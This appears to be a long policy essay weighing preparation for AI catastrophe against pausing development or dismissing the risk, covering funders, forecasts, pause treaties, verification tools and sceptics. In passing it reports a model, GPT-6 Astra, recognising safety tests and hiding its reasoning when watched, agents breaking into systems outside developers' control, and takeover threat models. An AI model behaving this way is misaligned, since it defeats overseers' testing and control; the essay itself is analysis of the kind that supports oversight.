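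Future donations may depend on AI companies too. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projects that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the money for scrutinising AI companies would then depend on those companies' valuations. If an evaluator found a problem serious enough to bring down a company's share price, the evaluator's own donors could lose money.

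Personal connections are harder to avoid in such a small field. Two of the 12 evaluators in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for which the round recommended $1.6 million. Evaluators in a different track recommended nearly all of that money. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who has commented on METR's report and the AI Futures Project's forecasts, was also an evaluator in the round, which recommended money for both groups. This does not show that anyone behaved improperly, and the fund deserves credit for publishing the names of nine evaluators. But a donor should not count a grant from this fund and praise from one of its evaluators as two independent endorsements.

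### Attention and changed decisions

The 2026 International AI Safety Report drew on 100 experts and runs to 220 pages. It makes no specific policy recommendations, and its authors hope it will start serious conversations among policymakers, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). That may help governments agree on the facts. Since there are no recommendations to track, anyone assessing the report's influence would have to find a decision that officials justified with its findings.

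In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario AI 2027. When Douthat asked whether the US could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. The scenario had got his attention, but the interview does not show that it changed any policy.

The UK AI Security Institute has much more direct access to ministers and can brief them in time to influence a decision. To show that a briefing had this effect, an assessor would need to know what ministers planned before it and what they did afterwards, and much of that information is likely to be confidential. A parliamentary committee or the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, would be better placed to find out than a private donor.

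Some effects are easier to trace. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models, found that Google's Gemini would comply with requests to persuade users to endorse mass violence. Founders Pledge reports that Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance with such requests by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge funds FAR.AI, so an independent retest of Gemini would strengthen the evidence.

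Events may influence policy more than any report does. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the government to evaluate the cyber capabilities of frontier models before release, with up to 30 days of early access. Founders Pledge explains this by arguing that sufficiently capable models force governments to respond, whatever their politics. If so, a think tank may do most good by having a workable policy draft ready when ministers want one. Its work could look useless for years until then, and a funder who demanded a policy change every year would stop funding it too soon.

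### Forecasts that change what they predict

A published forecast can alter the event it describes. Suppose an attack on the power grid would have a 30% chance of success if nobody issued a warning, and each percentage point in the forecast prompts enough extra defence to lower that chance by half a point. If f is the published forecast, the actual chance is:

p = 30% − 0.5f

Publishing a forecast of 30% lowers the chance to 15%, which makes the forecast wrong. Only a forecast of 20% would remain correct after publication. The 30% forecast is self-defeating, but it may have done what the government paid for by lowering the risk.

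Forecasts of AI progress can instead make the predicted event more likely. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of building AGI by 2030 if nobody predicts it, and each percentage point in the forecast attracts enough money and talent to raise that chance by half a point. The forecast that remains correct after people respond to it is again 20%. A forecast of 40% would raise the actual chance to 30%, so it would be 10 points too high, compared with 30 points before anyone read it.

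Sometimes no single forecast can be accurate, because the forecast itself affects the outcome. Suppose a government acts only on a forecast of 25% or more, and acting cuts the chance of a successful attack from 30% to 5%. Any forecast of 25% or more is then too high, because the chance falls to 5%, and any forecast below 25% is too low, because the chance stays at 30%. The forecaster can avoid this by publishing two conditional forecasts, 30% if the government does nothing and 5% if it acts. Once the government has decided, an assessor grades only the forecast that applies.

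Forecasts also affect forecasters' income. Coefficient Giving says it is making larger and faster grants partly because many experts now expect transformative AI sooner. Many of those expectations draw on data from Epoch AI, which is roughly tripling its capacity with Coefficient Giving's support. The head of the grant programme says that AI companies' revenue and personal experience with AI also changed the programme's outlook, and that most of the grants would be worth making even if transformative AI arrived later. Even so, a group that predicts early AGI increases demand for its own work, so funders have a reason to support some competent forecasters who expect slower progress.

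When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the forecaster can always claim that the forecast was self-defeating, meaning that the warning prevented the disaster. An assessor can check whether anyone acted on the warning. If nobody did, the forecaster can't claim the credit. If power companies strengthened their defences in response, the assessor can look in their logs for attacks that the new measures blocked, and compare their losses with those of similar companies that ignored the advice.

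## Preparing compared with pausing or slowing development

Testers, forecasters and planners work while AI companies keep building more capable systems. Funders who doubt that preparation can keep up could instead support people who want to stop or slow AI development. Proposals for doing so vary widely, and the objections to one often don't apply to another.

### What each proposal would stop

The best-known proposal came from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, which published an open letter in March 2023 asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company did so.

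Other campaigners want a ban with conditions for lifting it. Signatories of the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty for such a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

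A pause can also wait for a trigger, as in those company safety policies that set conditions for halting development.

Pacing slows development without halting it. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. The news agency ANI summarised his three steps as placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress within the industry, and cooperating globally.

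| Proposal | Who acts | What stops or slows | What ends it | How others check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | AI laboratories, or governments if they refuse | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | The passing of at least six months | The pause should be verifiable, but the letter gives no method |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Not specified | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support | Not specified |
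| MIRI's draft treaty | A coalition led by the US and China | Large training runs, and research towards superintelligence | Proven methods of keeping AI under control, among other conditions | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews, spying |
| Company policies | Each company | Development of a model that crosses a threshold | Safeguards the company considers adequate | Mostly the company's own tests |
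| Employees' letter | The US government, with other countries | Nothing yet, since the signatories want the ability to slow automated AI research | Not specified | Tools that engineers have yet to develop |
| Amodei's essay | AI companies, then governments | The pace of the most advanced development | No end point among the three steps | Evaluators inside the companies |

### MIRI's draft treaty

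The treaty measures the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. It would prohibit new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so nobody could train another model on that scale, but people could keep using existing ones.

To enforce these limits, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones and send inspectors to the data centres that hold them. Anyone could keep a cluster equivalent to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Such a cluster, running at half its rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, could pass the lower limit in about two weeks but would need around four years to reach the upper one.

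The treaty also restricts research, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after a little over four years (log₃ 100 = 4.2), a training run at the lower limit would match one done today at the upper limit. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, which the Institute for Progress considers possible, this would take two years.

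This makes the research ban essential, but it is also the hardest part of the agreement to verify, because a researcher can work out an idea on paper, while a data centre needs thousands of chips and a large power supply. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to watch the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills. They accept that a single discovery could undermine the agreement with little warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought around two years' worth of ordinary progress.

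Scher and colleagues expect the halt might last decades. Before lifting it, leaders might require years of success in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to build superintelligence cautiously. They acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, imposing costs on industry, and risking leaks of secrets to inspectors. They also accept that governments are not yet willing to sign it, and propose starting with transparency measures.

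### The case that preparation is not enough

Emergency powers and rehearsed response plans are useful only while somebody can still use them. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI institute who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, made the danger of losing that ability the subject of his Hinton Lectures in November 2026. He sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, in which AI systems would be in control and a president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen fighting the US military.

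Christiano thinks that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would make the chance of a takeover roughly even. He says that no model or record of similar events supports any particular number, so his estimate is open to the objection Narayanan and Kapoor raised against other probabilities of catastrophe.

Christiano's argument for slowing down soon depends less on that figure. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi quotes him as saying that AI companies' security is so weak that if one of them built a very powerful system and held it back, there is a good chance that somebody would steal the system or the techniques behind it. Methods of assessing risk are probably also too immature to show when development is going wrong. A government that waits for clear danger before slowing AI may therefore be unable to slow it. Christiano would slow down now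 and use the time to build the security and governance needed to stop later.

Defences may also arrive too late. Scher and colleagues expect that AI will be able to attack critical computer systems before anyone has used it to secure them all, and they doubt that defences against some biological weapons can ever catch up. The Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, leaving the US about four months to prepare. One of the institute's proposals, a national programme to find and fix flaws in open-source software, would take three years.

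Critics of preparation also worry that companies can use their tests as an excuse to keep racing. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it. But testing had also led OpenAI to delay its biggest training run, so it isn't only an excuse. The worry is most justified when a company has not said in advance what it will do if a test is inconclusive.

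Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four strategies, including a "light-touch" world much like today's. Their preferred strategy starts with an *off switch*, the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand, and leads to a halt. These are their ratings of the risks:

| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
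|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then an international halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government project that races for control of AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of private companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries deter one another by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The halt scores best partly because the ratings are for a halt that governments have achieved. An attempt could fail and leave countries racing with less trust than before. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" as a drawback, but the four risk columns don't include it. The ratings are also their own judgements, and both work for MIRI. Their case for an off switch is easier to accept than their case for using it, since people who disagree about the danger can still want the ability to stop.

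Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the treaty. In the 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperforms humans at every task, so most gave less than 10%. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. Someone who accepts that figure could reasonably support building an off switch but oppose a halt lasting decades.

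### The case against a halt

The usual objection to a pause is that rivals would continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, which is why they want a global treaty. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. Chinese companies would also slow down, because they train on the outputs of American models and use American discoveries.

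Weak security further complicates the objection. If China can steal the best American models, racing ahead gives it better models to steal. Slowing down while rapidly improving security might even widen the American lead. Nobody has tested this, and it depends on companies improving their security faster than Chinese developers learn to manage without American help.

Computing power could also build up during a halt. If companies kept buying chips during a three-year halt and their computing power tripled each year, they would have 27 times as much when it ended, and could make in months the progress that the halt was meant to spread over years. The AI Futures Project calls this unused computing power "dry tinder". Companies could use the chips to serve customers during the halt, but could still switch them to training afterwards. A treaty that stopped chip production would avoid the build-up,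 but at a much higher economic cost.

Pausing or slowing development would delay the benefits of more capable AI, which might cure diseases or speed up economic growth. A halt on training would leave current models available, and businesses and scientists are still learning to use them. The loss would therefore be the extra benefit of future models, which is as uncertain as their danger. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano himself sees risks in not using advanced AI while others do.

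Governments could misuse the powers needed to halt AI development. A state that tracks chips, monitors training and interviews researchers could use the information against its opponents. Scher and colleagues reply that letting one company control a superintelligence would concentrate power far more. That is a good reply if superintelligence is close, but if it is distant or impossible, the surveillance would create a risk of misuse without preventing a greater danger.

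The US administration opposes a slowdown. In late September 2026, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. Days earlier, he had agreed to a dialogue with China on AI risks. The dialogue could prepare for a later agreement without committing either country to slow down.

### A middle position: prepare to pace

The Institute for Progress (IFP) found the request in the employees' letter too vague to judge, since it could cover anything from modest safety rules to a halt. IFP considered the claim of rapid progress towards automated AI research well supported, but was less sure how much such automation would speed up AI development or how dangerous it would be. METR's November report on Anthropic has since strengthened the evidence for a speed-up.

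IFP wants the government to prepare for pacing now without deciding whether to do it. It set five criteria for near-term measures:

- They target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- They slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
- They cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous.
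- They do not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
- They do not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

The cost-benefit criterion resembles the robustness argument for a testing team. The criterion rules out an immediate pause, which would be expensive if the danger turned out to be small.

In its 23 recommendations, IFP calls on Congress to give CAISSI at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its current budget, and to let it place staff inside AI companies. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would spend $80 million a year on an early-warning system for pathogens. Intelligence agencies would look for large stocks of AI chips abroad. A new consortium of government, industry and philanthropists would develop ways to verify how data centres use their chips.

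Verification matters because without it, IFP warns, pacing could become a euphemism for pausing. If inspectors can't distinguish dangerous research from ordinary business, they may have to shut down both. IFP describes four partial solutions:

- *Power meters* record a data centre's electricity use, since training tends to draw power in large, coordinated peaks and serving customers draws it more evenly.
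- *Secure chips* report what software they are running without revealing its contents.
- *Spot checks* re-run a small sample of a data centre's work to see whether the results match its declared use.
- *AI inspectors* examine confidential records, report only whether the operator has kept to the agreement, and then wipe their memory.

Spot checks can work with small samples. If a company hides 300 forbidden jobs among its others and inspectors re-run a random 1% of all the jobs, the chance of catching at least one forbidden job is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. But this works only if the company runs those jobs in a data centre that inspectors know about, and if the checks can expose a job disguised as something else.

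None of these tools is mature, and IFP reports that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on them. It proposes a contest in which teams run small clusters under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching other teams that cheat. State intelligence services would be more capable opponents than these teams, but the contest would expose the tools' obvious weaknesses.

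#### What would trigger pacing

IFP proposes that CAISSI, advised by companies and outside experts, set thresholds for automated AI research. If a company's research crossed a threshold, the government would consider encouraging the company to move staff and computing power to safety research, defences against AI attacks, or products for customers. Even then, AI could improve much faster than it does today.

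IFP's example thresholds are illustrations, not firm proposals. One threshold could be a given improvement in test scores within a set time. Another could be an AI system finding an efficient way to break a major encryption system. For biology, the threshold could be the use of AI to design and make an effective weapon with commercial equipment below a certain cost. For misalignment, it could be one or more incidents that together cause a set amount of harm.

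The December 2026 announcement about AI and cryptography shows how much the wording of a threshold matters. Officials could argue for weeks about whether discoveries that pose no immediate and widespread threat crossed IFP's example threshold. The examples for biology and misalignment have a different weakness, because both would be crossed only after someone had made a weapon or an AI system had done harm. Measuring the speed of research could give earlier warning, although METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that evaluators would need confidential data to do this.

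One of IFP's recommendations could also make another harder to carry out. IFP wants stricter export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, which it expects to add several months to an American lead of about eight months. Combined with measures to stop Chinese companies copying or stealing American models, the controls might in the best case extend the lead to over two years and leave more time for caution. But IFP also wants China to help develop joint guidelines and verification methods. American and Soviet negotiators cooperated on nuclear weapons while their countries competed elsewhere, but China may be less willing to accept inspections from a country that is trying to keep it behind.

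### Plans from a forecasting group

The AI Futures Project moved from forecasting to advocacy in July 2026. *How to pace the US frontier* offers four options for American companies. The government could adopt them in order, but would choose only one of the middle two.

| Option | Rule | How auditors would check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | Confirm that none goes to research or training | Staff can still improve efficiency, and companies may store up data for later |
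| Shares of computing power | For example, at least 70% serves customers and 25% goes to published safety research | Inspect usage inside the company and check that it publishes the safety work | Safety research can also make AI more capable |
| Older models only | Companies may use AI in their research only if it finished training, say, nine months earlier | Review what each model does | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
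| Risk limit | For example, each company's operations carry less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month | Average the estimates of independent assessors | Estimates are subjective and open to pressure |

The AI Futures Project thinks the government could impose the temporary pause with almost no preparation. It considers the risk limit the best option if done well, because a company could keep advancing if it had strong evidence of safety and would otherwise have to stop.

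The 1% monthly limit still allows a large total risk. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, independently of one another, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or 42%. This is close to the 40% that the project gives as an example of what regulation might achieve, compared with 75% at full speed. But if pacing stretched the dangerous period to 30 months and each company still used its full 1%, the total would reach 60%. To keep the total from rising, a regulator would have to tighten the limit as the period grew longer.

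The project's members are confident that aggressive pacing should start around the arrival of an automated coder, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Some think starting at once would clearly help, while others expect little or no benefit from it. An early slowdown mostly delays the dangerous period, while a later one lengthens it and gives researchers more time to use more capable AI for safety work. But waiting risks starting too late, because people may still be arguing about whether an automated coder has arrived when more dangerous systems appear.

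The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario for international action that is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, American and Chinese leaders delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

According to *Executive summary*, a reader's summary by hardlyworking1, countries would first declare their data centres and stop all new training while they negotiate. Training would then resume under rules requiring companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would check compliance. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, explains the reasoning on verification: about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in data centres large enough to declare, the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and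 a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

That last argument works only after training resumes. During a complete halt, a secret project has no open competitors to keep pace with, and the danger it poses grows the longer the halt lasts. Plan A avoids this by making the halt temporary, but progress then continues and has to be managed.

The plan addresses the problem of stored-up hardware by making progress reversible. If the agreement collapses, each side can destroy computing power the other has built under it. The US might put new data centres in Mongolia and China might put its own in Canada, so that a rival could disable them without attacking the other's territory. This would reduce the reward for breaking the deal, but leaders would have to place some of their most valuable infrastructure within an adversary's reach. A reader commenting on the announcement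 objected that the plan assumes politicians will soon see AI the way the safety community does. The paper claims only that the plan is plausible enough to aim for.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts and policy proposals now support each other, since a forecast of early danger strengthens the case for its proposals. The forecasts can still be assessed separately, because the published dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a slowdown delayed advanced AI, the delay would not by itself prove those dates wrong.

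### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic halted some work in 2026 after their AI systems broke into other organisations' computers. The table draws on OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Axios, the Associated Press and Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward.

| Company | What it paused | How long |
|---|---|---|
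| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking skills, and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, described on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training of its latest models | From late September, until it was confident of additional safeguards |

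These pauses show that a company can stop expensive work within days, without a treaty or a new law. But the August pauses lasted weeks, covered only some activities, and ended when each company decided for itself to resume, so they don't show that an industry-wide halt would last. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled covers the same autumn, so rapid progress over the year is evidently possible despite a partial pause.

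Competition makes longer voluntary pauses unlikely. Rodriguez points out that every week of delay gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. An agreement between companies would weaken competition as an excuse, but only if each company could see that the others were complying.

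### After the November elections

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November 2026. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants a slowdown, gives them at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. An AI bill backed by every Democrat would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes required to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans.

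Wiblin thinks some AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes, but he does not see enough support to force a real slowdown over the president's opposition. In polls he cites, 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly. These polls don't show which restrictions voters would accept once they learned the drawbacks.

He expects more from measures with bipartisan support, such as better protection for model weights, stricter export controls, whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reports. Congress could also add money for CAISSI to a defence or spending bill that would be hard for the president to veto. Senators could question nominees about AI, and committees could make company staff testify under oath. These measures would help the government prepare, whether or not it ordered a pause.

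Wiblin guesses that stronger action will require another shock at least as alarming as the Hugging Face attack. He wants people to draft good laws beforehand, because politicians responding to such a shock would be working quickly, under public anger and often with little knowledge of AI. IFP, on the other side of the argument, similarly fears that a frightened government would adopt crude measures, such as a ban on new data centres, that block useful AI along with dangerous research.

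### What a pause needs, and what it competes with

Governments could not enforce a lasting pause without much of the equipment, staff and law that preparation would provide.

| Preparation | Use in a pause | Use without one |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and data centres | Finding forbidden training | Tracing smuggled chips and searching for an escaped model |
| Verification tools | Proving compliance without revealing secrets | Proving that companies leave dangerous biological data out of training |
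| Auditors inside AI companies | Checking how companies use their computing power | Warning that AI is speeding up AI research |
| Security for model weights | Preventing rivals from stealing and developing a paused model | Keeping dangerous models from criminals and hostile states |
| Legal power to halt training or use | Ordering the pause and punishing violations | Suspending a dangerous model during a crisis |

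The chip register and the verification tools should come early, because the number of unmonitored chips grows while governments wait. Governments also need time to establish the legal authority for a pause, even if American officials could improvise a short domestic one. Better hospitals, stockpiles and engineers who can run a power grid by hand do little to enforce a pause, but a country would still need them if someone broke the agreement or misused an existing model.

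Preparing for catastrophic risks and trying to pause AI development compete little for money at first. The prototype secure data centre that IFP recommends would cost $37–50 million by RAND's estimate, which a large funder could easily afford. They compete more for skilled people, who are scarcer. An engineer who designs tamper-resistant chips or audits an AI company could support either a treaty or ordinary security, but a lawyer drafting a global ban has less time to write rules for a domestic emergency.

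Timing creates a harder conflict between preparing and slowing down, because if the shortest timelines are right, new institutions would come too late unless development slowed first. IFP's plans to speed up the construction of power stations and data centres would worsen this conflict by increasing the computing power that would have to be monitored under a future agreement.

Political support may be the scarcest resource for both preparing and pausing. If officials see a testing institute as the first step towards a ban, an administration hostile to slowing AI may cut the institute's budget, and companies may give it less access. Campaigners who treat better testing as a substitute for a pause may lose the public pressure that could bring one about. People working on preparation and people seeking a pause can best cooperate on ways to verify that a pause is being followed. Without verification,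 governments that agreed to a pause in an emergency might have to shut down most of their AI chips, including those serving hospitals and businesses.

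## Preparing compared with dismissing the risk

Some people reject both a pause and special preparations because they think forecasts of an AI catastrophe are wrong or address the wrong question. Their reasons differ, so evidence that refutes one sceptic's argument may not affect another's.

### Four kinds of sceptic

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, thinks today's methods will not produce human-level AI. He argues that language models have no model of the world, no sensory contact with it and no ability to plan, according to a summary by Sarma and colleagues. LeCun would replace them with systems that learn by observing the world. The French outlet Alliancy reported that in September 2026 he still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts deep learning itself, which all the leading models use.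 That month he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to Expansión.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider probabilities of catastrophe too unreliable to guide policy. They do expect powerful AI, but think it will spread slowly enough for ordinary institutions to adapt. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, calls AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. In slides of the same title for a World Bank conference, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products built on it, and both from the long process of adopting the products and reorganising around them. In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he said that the effects will take decades, that "we're not AI skeptics", and that he is glad people are researching existential threats.

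The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru object to the focus on catastrophic risk. In a reply to the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, they and two co-authors argued that it drew attention away from existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers, and from the companies responsible. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in their 2025 book *The AI Con* that predictions of doom also help sell AI by making it look more powerful than it is. Some such critics also reject Narayanan and Kapoor's position. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) treats calling AI normal as a rhetorical move.

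Some investors and officials think the risk is small compared with the harm of holding AI back. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Vice President Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he had come to discuss AI opportunity rather than AI safety. President Trump took a similar position in September 2026, when he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

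These views can conflict. Andreessen's argument depends on AI being powerful enough to save many lives, while Bender thinks the companies exaggerate what it can do.

### What the views depend on

Sarma and colleagues trace most disagreement about AGI to three questions.

| Question | Answer a sceptic relies on | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Can companies reach AGI by giving current kinds of model more computing power and data? | No (LeCun, Marcus) | Models from training runs costing $10 billion or more cope reliably with tasks unlike those they trained on |
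| How fast will capable AI change the economy? | Over decades (Narayanan and Kapoor) | AI systems overcome the usual obstacles to adoption by themselves |
| How fast will AI improve once it does AI research? | Outside bottlenecks will limit it (Narayanan and Kapoor) | AI does a fast-rising share of the research, and progress speeds up with it |

Bender, Gebru and Andreessen's arguments are largely about priorities, so they depend less on the answers. Sarma and colleagues note that an official and an investor who accept the same forecast can still weigh security against innovation differently.

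### Whether scaling is enough

Test scores in 2026 were evidence against the view that current models would stall on unfamiliar problems. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle environments that people can solve completely. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March, the best score by a leading model was about 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up.

Both sides expected scores to rise, so that result does not settle the question. Developers can also tune a model to a test's format without making it better at anything else. Sarma and colleagues would give more weight to reasoning about causes and to long problems of an unfamiliar kind, but they say nobody has a good way to tell real generalisation from skilful recombination of training data.

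A stronger form of the doubt is that current AI systems cannot invent the ideas needed to build their replacements. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician, Levent Alpöge, said he believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved mathematical problem, while working with Claude. Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* that the claim was still unverified. A correct proof would count against the doubt, but how much would depend on which ideas came from Alpöge rather than Claude.

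Even if LeCun is right about language models, his timetable still gives reason to prepare. In 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and perhaps much longer. If a government's new agency needs five years to become useful, the government cannot safely ignore a date ten years away. A gang can also use a model well short of human-level intelligence to break into an electricity company, so LeCun's argument gives little reason to neglect cyber defence, though it does give reason to doubt plans for superintelligence by 2028.

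### How fast AI spreads

The economic evidence has mostly favoured Narayanan and Kapoor. The journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about AI's dangers, accepted in May 2026 that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that looked easy to automate. Narayanan writes in a September note that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release products only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear.

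AI's slow economic effects so far are weaker evidence than they seem, because either a modest technology or a revolutionary one could produce today's figures. Electricity, for example, took decades to raise measured productivity. Those who expect rapid change argue that more capable systems will solve their own deployment problems, a claim that data on current systems cannot test. According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. That period is almost over, but people could still disagree about how reliable the assistant must be.

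Slow adoption also gives little protection from misuse, because a criminal can use a new model the day it appears, without the years a hospital needs to reorganise around AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and their argument about misuse depends instead on whether defenders can keep up with attackers.

### How fast AI improves itself

Narayanan's position is most vulnerable to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors that do the same. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), he says the framework holds unless this kind of discontinuity occurs.

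To see how close it is, he, Kapoor and others ran an experiment, described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They gave AI agents the main research questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days to work and thousands of dollars for computing. The researchers who wrote the papers reviewed the results and rejected both. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and stopped with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

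The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The researchers also acknowledge that their known views could have influenced the work, and they recruited colleagues who did not share all of those views. Still, the experiment tests the messy part of research, which METR's study of Anthropic could not measure well because it focused on well-specified tasks.

Both findings could be right, as a formula called Amdahl's law makes clear. If AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor of k, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole speeds up by:

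1 / [(1 − s) + s/k]

Research goes only 1.98 times as fast if AI does half the work 100 times faster, but almost 17 times as fast if AI does 95% of the work at that speed. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is therefore consistent with human judgement remaining a lasting bottleneck, but also with AI steadily taking over the remaining work. To tell which is happening, forecasters need to know whether AI's share of the work keeps growing, and whether companies can reorganise research to depend less on tasks AI does badly.

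Automating research might also fail to produce runaway growth. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating research would not be enough to produce superintelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that capability can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if the time each round of improvement takes rapidly approaches zero. Even if each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last, the horizon would never become infinite as long as companies needed at least a month to train and test each model. But a horizon that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, so officials should take little reassurance from this limit.

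### Incidents with limited harm

AI agents broke into hundreds of company and government systems in 2026, but the known damage was far from catastrophic. In *AI #195*, Zvi describes another rise in cyber incidents in November. Most came with assurances that the cause was something other than an attack, such as AI overloading a system or a hurried repair crashing it.

A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk is small, though people who hold that view can fairly say that the year's worst fears did not come true. Such a year is certain if the yearly chance of catastrophe is zero and 98% likely if the chance is 2%, a ratio of only 1.02.

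The incidents affect Bender and Gebru's argument differently. Agents have now acted outside their developers' control, with identifiable victims and companies to hold responsible. A critic who cares only about actual damage therefore has a reason to want incident reports and better monitoring of agents.

### Resilience before restriction

Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs but not about safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he asks whether AI is normal. Narayanan and Kapoor summarise his answer as saying that AI develops dangerous abilities that surprise even its makers, and that this justifies extraordinary government action. They reply in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026).

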